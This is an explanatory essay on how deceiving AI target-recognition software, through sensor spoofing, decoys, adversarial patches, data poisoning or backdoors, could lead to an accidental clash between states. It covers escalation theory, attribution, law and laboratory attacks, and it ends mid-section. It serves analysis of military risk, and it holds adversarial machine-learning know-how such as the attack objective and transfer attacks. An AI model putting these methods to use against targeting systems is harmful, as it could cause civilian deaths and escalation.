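# Spoofed Sensors and AI Target Recognition as a Cause of Accidental Military Escalation

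## How a deceived sensor could lead to an unintended clash between states

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and labels them, for example as a tank or a bus. Armed forces run it on data from cameras, infrared imagers and radars, which produce far more than people can look through. The labels can be wrong, and an adversary can try to cause such errors. If a strike based on a wrong label killed another state's civilians, that state might take it for a deliberate attack and hit back. Strategists call this accidental escalation, which means that a conflict grows because of an event that no responsible authority intended. No publicly documented incident includes every step from a deceived sensor to a state's retaliation. Researchers have studied the steps separately, some closely and some hardly at all.

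In a hypothetical case, State A flies an armed patrol drone along its disputed border with State B. One night, eleven lorries carry villagers out of a flooded valley on B's side. Someone has hidden heaters and metal reflectors under the tarpaulins so that the lorries resemble rocket launchers in infrared and on radar. The drone's software labels each vehicle "rocket launcher" with a confidence score of 0.91. The operator has about a minute before the convoy enters a tunnel, and A's army has been expecting a rocket attack all week. The operator gets permission and fires. By morning, B's government has pictures of dead families and of a very accurate strike. It concludes that A killed the villagers deliberately, and shells the drone's airfield.

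An unintended clash would develop in five steps. Someone deceives the sensor or the software behind it, the software labels a civilian object as military, the operator accepts the label, the strike hits another state's civilians, and that state treats the strike as intended and responds. The sequence can stop at any step. The heaters may be recognizable as heaters, the operator may notice a child on a tailgate, a commander may refuse permission, or the other state may accept an apology.

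### From sensor to screen

ATR systems usually work in two stages. *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993) describes a detection stage that discards most of the sensor data, then a recognition stage that turns the rest into a list of targets. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the same layout, with a "prescreener" that picks out anomalies and a classifier that rejects clutter and assigns each remaining object a category. According to IEEE's *Target recognition*, the standard tool for extracting an object's features from camera and infrared data is now the deep convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns from large sets of labelled images.

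The customer fixes the tree of categories in advance (vehicle, tracked vehicle, tank, T-72). Designers can include a branch for "other", but the software has no wider understanding to fall back on. Jatho and Kroll (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Naval Institute's journal, that a recogniser will still produce an answer when none of its known patterns applies.

Each detection carries a score, and engineers choose a threshold above which the system reports a target. Lowering the threshold finds more real targets and also raises more false alarms. The textbook chapter measures the trade-off with two ratios:

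- probability of detection = correct detections ÷ real targets present
- probability of false alarm = false alarms ÷ opportunities for a false alarm

Neither ratio answers the operator's question, which is how likely this particular box is to be right. That depends on a third ratio, correct detections divided by all reported detections, and so on how rare real targets are. Suppose a system catches 95% of rocket launchers and wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles, and that one launcher uses the border road for every thousand civilian vehicles. It will then raise about ten false alarms for each true one, with nobody deceiving anyone. (The figures are invented. Real ones are hard to get: the chapter notes that confirming a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would mean checking the ground truth over an area nearly the size of Connecticut.)

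A probability in this field, such as the 0.91 on the operator's screen, measures past performance on a test set. The chapter warns that it predicts future performance only so far as the new data resemble the old, and a deceiver tries to make them differ. The score also depends on what testers count as correct. If a military truck is a target, they have to decide whether flagging an identical civilian truck is a correct detection or a false alarm. A system that scored well when such flags counted as correct could be dangerous on a road full of refugees.

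The operator also sees different images from those the software processes. In the chapter's example, the software receives 14-bit images at 120 frames a second, while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30 frames a second with the software's annotations drawn on top. An operator checking a label therefore has less visual information than the software had, and the video already shows the label.

### Who chooses the target

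The operator in the border case uses a decision-support system, which is software that gives analysis or recommendations, such as proposed targets, to a human who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon makes that decision itself. States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the US definition is influential. It covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full wording, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

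The line is less firm than it looks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) notes that a "specific target group" could in theory mean a formation identified by the drone's computer vision. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) adds that the same loitering munition (a drone that circles, then dives on a target) may switch between human-authorised and machine-executed modes during a mission. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the US wording.

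Of the five links, acceptance is the one that varies with the type of system. A fully autonomous weapon doesn't need a person to accept its label, so a false one leads straight to an attack unless another safeguard stops it. With a supervised weapon, the attack goes ahead unless someone presses the override in time. With decision support, a person must still accept the label, though how much protection this gives is an open question. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story about an imaginary war, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind a machine's recommendation and skips some of it. The story is fiction and can't show how often this happens, but it reflects a familiar worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Jatho and Kroll illustrate the difficulty with a machine that scores 98% on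 a set of test scenarios and a trained human who scores 88%. An operator under fire has a decent argument for trusting the machine, but can't tell whether it is wrong in the case at hand.

### Four ways in

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or its software a false but believable signal so that it gives a false reading. This can work without altering the sensor's image. An automatic target recognition (ATR) system uses latitude, longitude and altitude from the aircraft's instruments to place a target on the map, so false satellite-navigation signals could make a correctly identified military column appear on the wrong side of a border, or a civilian convoy appear at a known rocket site.

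The heaters and reflectors in the invented border case belong to a different method, which alters the object or scene in front of the sensor and leaves the sensor alone. The older form of this method is the decoy, a physical object that imitates a real target. The newer form is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. An adversarial patch does this with a printed or painted pattern. Armies mostly use these methods to hide real vehicles or to make the enemy waste missiles on decoys. The border case requires making real civilians look military, and success at hiding a tank from software is weak evidence that anyone can do that.

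An attacker can also act much earlier, through data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines as inserting or modifying some of a model's training samples. One type plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears and then makes the error the attacker wants. The attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the scene where the pattern must appear. For a military model, access to the training data could be the harder of the two to get, because the training images may be secret.

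Finally, an attacker can alter pictures, labels and coordinates as they travel by radio and network to the operator, even if the sensor worked correctly. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in their 2020 doctrine on electromagnetic operations, define "electromagnetic intrusion" as the deliberate insertion of energy into transmission paths to deceive operators or cause confusion. An attacker could also break into the network. NIST leaves attacks on the platform that runs a model to ordinary cybersecurity, so a team that tested only the model would miss these attacks.

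Using several sensors at once helps with some of this. IEEE reports that combining camera and infrared data raises the probability of detection by 11 to 17 percent. This helps find targets, but Jatho and Kroll consider it an open question whether combining sensors makes deception harder. They argue, without measurements, that a deceiver has to fool more sensors, but that the number of possible tricks grows faster than the number of valid inputs.

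Jamming, unlike spoofing, drowns a sensor or radio link in noise so that it reports little or nothing. The Association of Old Crows' *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026), from a professional society for electronic warfare, lists jamming radars and spoofing GPS as separate forms of attack. An operator often knows when a sensor is jammed but may see no sign of spoofing. Jamming could still make the border case worse by blocking a second look or a call to headquarters, but it would not make a sensor report rocket launchers.

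A system can also misidentify a target without any interference from an adversary. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model that learned its targets in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The Federation of American Scientists, quoting the 2012 version of the US directive, lists human error, malfunctions and coding mistakes alongside enemy cyberattack as causes of unintended engagements. Both A's and B's governments might find it hard to determine the cause from the wreckage. The distinction still matters for estimating the risk, because testers can try to measure the rate of ordinary errors, whereas a deceiver looks for the inputs on which the system fails.

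### Accidental, inadvertent, deliberate

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds exist in the minds of the participants, so one side can cross a line that it cannot see. The study separates three mechanisms:

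- Deliberate escalation: a state crosses a threshold more or less knowingly, to gain an advantage, send a signal or punish.
- Inadvertent escalation: a state acts on purpose but does not see that the other side will regard the act as escalation. China's entry into the Korean War, after UN forces drove north, is the study's main example.
- Accidental escalation: the event itself was unintended, as when bombers hit the wrong target through a navigation error or a misidentification.

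The strike on the convoy fits the last definition, because the operator meant to hit rocket launchers. But the deceiver acted on purpose. If the deceiver was a third state hoping to set A and B against each other, the result would be catalytic war, a war between two states that an outsider sets off. If B's own army rigged the lorries only to make A waste missiles, and never imagined that A would strike across the border, the deception would look more like inadvertent escalation. B's shelling of the airfield is deliberate, even if B wants no wider war and considers it a measured reply. *Dangerous Thresholds* calls its mechanisms "different but not always separate", and here they occur one after another in a single night.

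The type of escalation matters because the remedies differ. The study recommends deterrence to prevent deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds to prevent inadvertent escalation, and discipline, training and good rules of engagement to prevent accidents. The measures against accidents are meant for problems that start within one's own forces, but a deceiver can study the rules of engagement and build a target that satisfies them. Deterring the deceiver requires attribution, which means working out who carried out an act and whether it was intentional.

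An accidental strike also does not start a war by itself. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by accident. The Royal Air Force chose to raid Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. CNAS (2024), the Washington think tank, argues that inadvertent wars, meaning those that break out without policymakers' authorisation, have been rare. In the border case, too, somebody in B's government has to choose to shell the airfield.

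### Multiplying the links

Missile engineers estimate the chance that a single shot destroys its target by multiplying the chances of each step, and the same arithmetic applies here. Write D for the deception, L for the false label, A for the operator's acceptance, S for the strike on foreign civilians and R for the response, and read the upright bar as "given":

P(whole sequence) = P(D) × P(L | D) × P(A | D, L) × P(S | D, L, A) × P(R | D, L, A, S)

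Suppose, for illustration, that the five values for one attempt are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.05. Their product is 0.0006. If the last value is known only to be between 0.01 and 0.5, the product could be anywhere from 0.00012 to 0.006, a fifty-fold range. Measuring the false-label rate to three decimal places would not narrow that range. Even at 0.0006 per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would give about a 45% chance of at least one full sequence. Real attempts would not be independent, since operators learn to recognise a trick and one bad strike changes how both sides interpret the next.

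The conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. A week of rocket warnings makes the operator readier to accept the label, and may also make B's government readier to see malice. An experiment on calm volunteers estimates how often people accept the label when calm, not how often they would after such a week. The method of deception also matters, because a printed pattern that fools software may look absurd to a person, while a heated lorry might fool both.

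| Link | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deceives the sensor or software | Field observation in wars and at sea | Whether the deception reached ATR software |
| The software labels a civilian object as military | Laboratory and outdoor tests | Whether fielded military systems fail in the same way |
| The operator accepts the label | Experiments on people who receive wrong machine advice; records of AI-assisted targeting | How the same people would act in a crisis, with lives at stake |
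| The strike hits another state's civilians | Records of AI-assisted targeting; past misidentifications | How much the software's label contributed |
| That state treats the strike as intended and responds | Survey experiments, war games, historical cases | What a particular government would do, especially if it suspected a deceiver |

Scenarios and theoretical models describe how the rows connect but supply no value for any of them. In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas connects them in general terms. She distinguishes built-in failures, deliberate attacks and human–machine errors, and argues that a malfunction can quickly open a path to miscalculation and escalation between states. Simmons-Edler and colleagues come closer to the convoy case with a scenario in which an AI-enabled border patrol mistakes warning shots for an attack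 and returns fire or recommends doing so, though nobody in it sets out to deceive the patrol.

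## Scenarios and theoretical models

Writers on strategy have described several ways a deceived machine could help start a conflict that neither government wanted. Most of these accounts are scenarios, but one is a mathematical model of deterrence that was built for cyberattacks and only partly fits the case of a deceived drone. Several of the accounts also explain what else has to go wrong before a deception leads to retaliation.

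### Errors that nobody can check

David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in an essay for IEEE Spectrum that the patterns used to fool machine-learning models usually mean nothing to people, so a commander can't easily predict when or where an enemy will use one, or how the system will respond. The risk might be tolerable in civilian life, because these patterns take careful work to make and rarely occur by chance, but an opponent in war has the time and motive to make them and often controls the ground that the sensors are watching.

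An operator who checks the image will catch errors such as software mistaking a turtle for a rifle. Danks accepts this remedy wherever an operator can be directly involved, but he doubts that it works for intelligence and surveillance, where software sifts more data than people could ever look at. Some systems filter data on the sensor itself and pass on only the unusual items, so the original image may no longer exist when someone asks for it. Even if it does, there may be no time to look. Armed forces could insist on software that explains its conclusions, but Danks thinks this would arguably limit performance. He ends by warning that a commander could reason soundly from false information.

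Danks also answers the objection that deception is as old as war, arguing that no ordinary trick would make an intelligence officer mistake a turtle for a rifle. That is true, but it partly weakens his case, because people catch bizarre mistakes fastest. An operator would find it harder to recognise the heated lorries in the border case as a deception.

His argument is strongest when nobody looks at the image before it influences a decision. Suppose State A's software counts rocket launchers near the border, and a general sees only that the count has doubled since Monday. A deceiver who inflated that count could produce the week of rocket warnings that makes an operator ready to fire, even though the false count would not have caused a strike on any particular lorry.

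### A war set off by a third party

During the Cold War, strategists feared catalytic war, which originally meant a small or new nuclear power deliberately starting a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened, and many considered the idea unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that it has become more plausible because a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to cause a nuclear war. It could do so by changing what two nuclear-armed governments believe about each other.

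Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point includes a false-flag scenario in which a non-state group targets two nuclear-armed rivals with manipulated data, spoofed signals or a flood of social media posts. Each state blames the other. One believes an attack is imminent and strikes first, and the other sees the strike as unprovoked and fights back. Johnson calls the deception of both states at once a "double-sided catalytic attack". In another scenario, false satellite images show one state's mobile missile launchers on the move, and its rival, unable to check the images and under pressure from its own military, strikes pre-emptively. In a third, hired hackers plant a deepfake video in a state's intelligence system that shows a rival's commanders plotting a first strike against it.

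The false-flag scenario only briefly covers its hardest step, in which a government goes from believing that an adversary interfered with its systems to believing that the adversary is about to attack, and then decides to attack first. Johnson explains this step by arguing that leaders in a crisis expect the worst, see what they expect to see, and take less care over attribution. In the summary's real-world example, a news site falsely reported in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter with a thinly veiled threat. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the report as fiction, and the incident led to no military action.

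Johnson also allows that the scenario could end better if analysts exposed the forgery or one government privately reassured the other. Private reassurance works only if both sides use the channel. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, recalls that Chinese officials did not answer the US defence secretary's calls during the 2023 spy balloon incident.

The border case gives the deceiver an advantage that none of these scenarios do. Johnson's third parties forge evidence of a threat, and an investigation may expose the forgery. In the border case, A does fire a missile that kills B's villagers. B's investigators will correctly conclude that A did it, and can be wrong only about whether A knew what it was shooting at.

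For both sides to be fooled in the border case, there would have to be a second trick, such as a bus on A's side rigged so that B's software labels it a missile carrier. Each government would then know that its own strike had been a mistake, which should make it more willing to believe that the other's was too. The states in Johnson's version have no such clue, since neither has made that kind of error.

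### Machines reacting to machines

Johnson's later book, *AI and the Bomb*, opens with an imaginary "flash war" between China and the United States. According to *Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2023 review of the book in Arms Control Today, the war lasts less than two hours and kills millions, and afterwards nobody on either side can explain exactly what happened. The term comes from the stock market's "flash crashes", in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and sent prices plunging.

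Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at CNAS, also makes the comparison to flash crashes in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In his scenario, each side speeds up its systems to keep pace with the other until the systems react to each other faster than people can follow, and the fighting may escalate before anyone can stop it. Markets adopted rules to contain flash crashes, as Danks notes. No authority can stop two hostile armies the way an exchange can halt trading for everybody.

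The border case would become a flash war only if B also responded automatically. B's radar might trace A's missile to its launch point and direct artillery fire there before any official had heard about the convoy. The first exchange of fire would then take place before anyone in B had time to form a view of A's intentions.

Physical limits make this less likely on land than in cyberspace or electronic warfare. Software can trade thousands of moves a second, but a drone has to fly to its target and a crew has to reload. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) is more dismissive, and jokes that war at machine speed is ten years away and always will be. That view now looks dated. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, cites a military analysis that described part of the 2026 war with Iran as a "90-second war" repeated over months, in which Iranian forces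 tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before loitering US drones destroyed them. However, these exchanges took place after the war had begun, and Singer finds no evidence linking AI to the decision to start it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that nuclear-armed states will probably avoid the riskiest uses of AI if they are confident in their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a first attack and hit back. Less confident states are more likely to automate in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. Horowitz also expects that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. In a talk reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz described the effect of conventional autonomous weapons on crises as a potentially large risk, and pointed out that fighting at machine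 speed can bring a quick defeat as well as a quick victory. A government that fears a quick defeat has a reason to shoot first.

Many Chinese specialists share these worries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 58 articles written between 2016 and 2020 by officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defence engineers and academics. These writers feared that reliance on AI would expose their systems to adversarial examples. Their most common argument about strategic stability was that AI could raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and weaken the ability to retaliate. Bresnick later reviewed more than 50 Chinese papers and found that almost all the writers who dealt with escalation expected AI to make it harder to control. This contradicts Chinese military theory, which holds that Beijing can manage crises and benefit from them. Bresnick cautions that none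 of the papers is authoritative guidance for the PLA and sees no sign that official policy will soon change.

The debate has since focused more on nuclear weapons. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that Chinese experts think AI-enabled cyberattacks could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. China also has more reason to process warning data with AI because it is moving towards a launch-on-warning posture, in which it would fire before incoming missiles landed. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, an openly political paper from Fudan University, blames Washington's pursuit of military superiority for the risk of pre-emptive nuclear strikes. A commentary in China-US Focus puts more weight on the lack of good crisis communication channels.

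All this is good evidence of what Chinese experts fear but weak evidence of what AI would do. CSET also found that the Chinese authors tended to overestimate American military AI, which bears more directly on the border case. An expert who believes that a rival's software rarely fails will struggle to believe that the software mistook a convoy of villagers for rocket launchers.

### Working back from a strike to an intention

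Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes that difficulty precise. Before the strike, B's government has some idea of how likely A is to attack such a target on purpose. This starting belief is the prior. After the strike, the rule gives:

P(meant | strike) = P(strike | meant) × P(meant) ÷ [P(strike | meant) × P(meant) + P(strike | not meant) × P(not meant)]

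Suppose that in calm times B puts the prior at 10%. It thinks a strike like this has a 50% chance of happening if A means to attack such a target and a 2% chance if A does not. Belief in intent then rises to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.018), or about 74%. Now suppose that the strike comes during a crisis, when B's prior is already 40%. The same strike takes B to 94%. Finally, suppose that B knows spoofing to be common along the border and raises its estimate for an unintended strike from 2% to 20%. The results fall to about 22% in calm times and 63% in a crisis. (All the inputs are invented.)

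| B's estimate for an unintended strike | Belief in intent, calm (prior 10%) | Belief in intent, crisis (prior 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, spoofing rare | 74% | 94% |
| 20%, spoofing common | 22% | 63% |

The evidence in every cell is the same very accurate strike on a convoy. In a crisis, B considers intent more likely than error even when it knows that spoofing is common. The 2% and 20% error rates are B's estimates, which may be far from A's true rate. If decoys fool A's drones every week and A keeps this secret, B will keep using the lower figure. Armies have good reason to hide such failures, since an enemy could exploit them.

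More openness would help an innocent A, but it would also let a guilty A use spoofing as an excuse. Suppose B retaliates only if it thinks a strike was more likely intentional than not. When unintended strikes are rare, B holds back only if its prior suspicion of A was below about 4%. When spoofing is common, that threshold rises to about 29%, so a state with a fairly bad reputation could kill villagers on purpose, blame its sensors and expect no retaliation.

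Physical evidence could help B distinguish an unintended strike from a deliberate one. If B's investigators find burnt-out heaters under the tarpaulins, and consider this ten times as likely after an unintended strike, their estimate of the probability that the strike was deliberate falls from 94% to about 63% in the crisis case. But A's government might have planted the heaters to make a deliberate killing look accidental. The best evidence would be the data that A's drone recorded, but A controls those data, may not want to show a rival how its sensors perform, and may not have kept the original images.

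### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

The calculation treats B's prior as fixed, but A may behave differently once it knows it has an excuse. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modelled how suspicion and behaviour affect each other. They were writing about cyberattacks, but note that the same problem arises in conventional war and counterinsurgency.

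The players are one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity, and decides whether to take it. The defender never sees who acted. It sees a signal, which stands for all the information it has about the event, including a "null" signal that means business as usual. It then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. Three kinds of error are possible:

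- False alarm: the defender perceives an attack when nobody attacked.
- Detection failure: an attack happens and the defender misses it.
- Misidentification: the defender blames the wrong attacker.

An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty party, and pays an extra cost of 1 if it hits an innocent one. Each player knows its own gains but not the others'. Write r(i, s) for the chance that the defender retaliates against attacker i after signal s, and b(i, s) for the defender's belief, after that signal, that i is guilty. Each side's best strategy is then a simple cutoff:

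- Attacker i attacks if x is greater than the sum, over all signals s, of [P(s | i attacks) − P(s | nobody attacks)] × r(i, s).
- The defender retaliates against i after signal s if y is greater than 1 − b(i, s).

An attacker weighs its gain against the extra risk of punishment that attacking brings, and the defender weighs its gain against the chance that it has the wrong suspect.

The main result comes from the belief b, which depends on both the signal and how often each suspect usually attacks. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every warning and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation for anything they do, so they attack more too. Baliga and his co-authors prove that the model nevertheless has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies that no player would gain by departing from.

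In their model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence, but more certainty about who attacked can weaken it. In one example, the United States retaliates against some attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers. It then learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, and can find it in some of their attacks. The Americans always retaliate when they find the snippet. When they don't, they think a false alarm more likely than before, and the chance that they retaliate falls from two-thirds to one-third. As a result, the probability of a North Korean attack rises from 25% to 33%. Something similar could happen on the border if B learned to intercept some of A's strike orders. A deliberate strike without an intercepted order would then look more innocent to B than before.

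Baliga and colleagues model false flags by letting one attacker imitate the others. Other things being equal, it most often imitates a rival that is aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify and easy to copy. They cite American officials' account that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of earlier hacks. By the same reasoning, a third state that wanted a border war would prefer to deceive the drones of a country with a record of bombing villages. The possibility of imitation also helps guilty states avoid retaliation. Baliga and colleagues suggest that the United States has been slow to retaliate for attacks traced to China partly because anybody might be hiding behind Chinese computers.

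The model also fits the excuse from the Bayes example if A and the deceiver are treated as two possible sources of one signal, a strike on a convoy. As deceivers become more active, A looks less guilty after each strike, so its incentive to strike on purpose grows. But the model's attackers don't care whether others suffer retaliation, and its imitator only wants to escape punishment, whereas someone trying to set off a catalytic war wants B to hit A. The model also ends with the defender's response, so it cannot represent a war that spreads after B has shelled the airfield.

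That ending affects the model's advice on weapons. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always improves deterrence. Adding a milder option can weaken it, because an unsure defender is tempted to use the mild weapon when it would otherwise have used the strong one. A government worried about escalation could still reasonably want the milder option.

The model's advice on doctrine is easier to apply here. A defender that can commit itself in advance should threaten more retaliation after some signals, but possibly less after an especially ambiguous attack. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, the same three economists and political scientists advise policymakers to act aggressively when they have the right information and to accept that no state can answer every cyberattack. For B, this would mean waiting for better evidence than photographs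 of the dead. It is unclear how much AI will help supply such evidence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that AI could improve attribution by processing large amounts of complex information, but could hamper it if many attackers used similar tools or copied one another's style.

### Whose attack was it?

If A can show that somebody deceived its drone into attacking the villagers, a dispute begins over who legally counts as the attacker. The law of armed conflict places its strictest duties on the attacker, who must check that a target is military, take feasible precautions, and hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, warns that when the attacker's identity is in doubt, each side may accuse the other and both may fail to carry out these duties.

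The traditional view treats the side whose weapon was deceived as the attacker. Deceiving an enemy's sensors is generally a lawful ruse, and a bomb that misses because of misdirection is still attributed to the side that dropped it. The opposing view judges an act by its consequences. Lawyers increasingly accept that a harmless-looking act, such as sending computer code, counts as an attack if it has violent effects. A sticker or a tampered dataset that makes a weapon fire at civilians could qualify on the same grounds.

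The *Oslo Manual* of 2020, an expert text that is not binding law, offers a compromise based on control and intent. A person who takes over an enemy weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the extent of their control and for as long as it lasts. Someone who interferes with the weapon only partly is also responsible if they intend to make it hit chosen targets or civilians. If they merely foresee that the weapon will become indiscriminate, they may breach general duties of care, but the weapon's owner keeps the attacker's obligations. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, similarly distinguishes the "parry", in which a defender deflects violence from its intended object without choosing where it lands.

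Kwik would go further and treat the deceiver as the attacker whenever the deceiver could foresee the harm. Many patterns that fool software are invisible to people, so even a careful owner may be unable to notice them in time. Under this test, a backdoor is very likely to count as an attack, because the deceiver controls when and how the error occurs. Ordinary data poisoning is less likely to count, because someone may use the corrupted system months later, in a place the poisoner could not predict.

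In the border case, a third state that rigged the lorries to get the villagers killed would be the attacker under both Kwik's test and the *Oslo Manual*. The two differ if B's own army rigged the lorries only to make A waste missiles. Kwik compares this motive to a British deception in the Second World War that used false intelligence reports to draw German bombs away from military targets and onto civilian neighbourhoods. The *Oslo Manual* would leave the attacker's duties with A, while Kwik would place them on B's army if it could foresee that A would fire on the convoy. Kwik's framework may not apply, however, because it covers tricks that exploit machine learning, and a heated lorry might have fooled a much older sensor.

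A would bear some blame under either approach, because the owner of a weapon must still monitor it, keep it reliable and intervene when it endangers civilians. Kwik also concedes that intent is hard to prove and that investigators would have to infer it from technical evidence. Probably only A, as the weapon's owner, could examine that evidence, so B would have to rely on A's account of why the weapon killed B's citizens.

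### The case against alarm

Sceptics doubt that AI adds much to these risks. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council report, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new vulnerabilities. An enemy can poison its data or spoof its sensors, but armed forces have long dealt with comparable cyber risks. In the scenario Kunertova considers most plausible, they manage the problem with disciplined security and resilient power supplies. Kunertova ranks people as the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of its data, algorithms and computing power, because they fall for phishing, have cognitive biases and lose skills they hand over to machines.

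Kunertova's other main argument is that states respond to what an attack does, and care much less about whether AI had a part in it. The report draws on a closed workshop in Washington, where experts discussed how NATO might respond to a fast, lethal attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They tended to put diplomacy and electronic warfare first, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered a nuclear weapon designed to produce an electromagnetic pulse the least likely response, and found its use over NATO territory unacceptable. Kunertova concludes from this that AI alone neither raises nor lowers the nuclear threshold. Officials may respond differently in a real attack than the experts expected.

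The argument works well against some of the nuclear scenarios but less well against the border case. The workshop found that the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties drive escalation, and a strike on a convoy of villagers would be escalatory on all three counts. Kunertova also accepts much of what the alarmed writers claim about causes, including that speed and opacity leave more room for misperception, that autonomy helps states deny responsibility, and that foreign interference in a complex system is hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction. B's investigators would face this last problem.

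Singer argues that leaders, not machines, choose war, and that no president or party chairman would hand over the most important decision of a lifetime or follow a computer's advice against their own judgement. US law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related PLA procurement requests found none for nuclear decision-making. Armed forces want AI to find and hit moving targets in conventional war, while most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

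This is a strong reply to the fear that software will start a nuclear war by itself. In the hypothetical border case, people decide both to strike and to retaliate, and the deceiver manipulates what they believe. Singer takes that danger seriously and argues that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. The PLA already rehearses ways to "break intelligence" in war games, with each side's AI distorting the other's view of reality. Faster weapons also shorten the time leaders have to correct a first impression. Singer points out that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days, and that officials had time to drop them. In the border case, B's government shells the airfield the morning after the strike, probably before anyone has examined the burnt-out lorries.

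## Laboratory attacks on target recognition software

The false label is the easiest part of the border case to study, because a researcher needs only a recognition model, some images and a way to alter them. Thousands of papers on such alterations have appeared since 2013. But many of the experiments with overhead images try to keep the software from detecting a vehicle, and there is much less evidence on the kind of false label that the border case requires.

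### How the search works

In training, developers adjust a recogniser's millions of internal numbers until it makes fewer mistakes. To find an adversarial example, an attacker leaves those numbers alone and adjusts the image, step by step, in whichever direction most increases the model's error. A limit on the size of the change keeps it faint enough to escape notice, or small enough to fit on a car roof. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change d that gives the

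largest error(f(x + d), y), with the size of d below a fixed limit

where x is the image, f is the model and y is the correct answer. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer looks instead for the change that brings the model's output closest to that answer.

Bruce Draper, who ran a programme on the problem at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told FlightGlobal in 2020 that recognition software tends to rely on fine visual texture, such as the ridges on bricks. He said that disrupting this texture can sometimes fool the software.

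A change that works on one image may fail on the next. Outdoors, a single printed pattern has to work on many images, so the search for a pattern must average the error over different angles, distances and lighting, which makes the pattern less effective. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this effect with simulated roof decals and software that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. When each of the 24 test images had its own printable decal, the attack succeeded on all of them, but a single printable decal designed for every vehicle, height and position succeeded on ten.

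Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to them, but can train a substitute model, find a change that fools it, and try that change on the real model. If the change also fools the real model, engineers say the attack transfers. Alhajjar's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), an article for NATO's air power centre, describes transfer as a way to approximate a white-box attack from outside.

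In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested how much an attacker gains from knowing about the target model. They attacked a small model that labelled 73% of a standard set of pictures correctly. A white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, reduced that to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the model's structure nor its training data still reduced it to 18%, or to 20% when the researchers blurred the attacker's own training images to imitate a different camera.

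Those attacks altered whole digital images, whereas someone painting a lorry controls only a small part of the picture. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of how to defend car detection from overhead cameras, therefore treats attacks with physical objects as weaker than traditional ones.

### Hiding a vehicle

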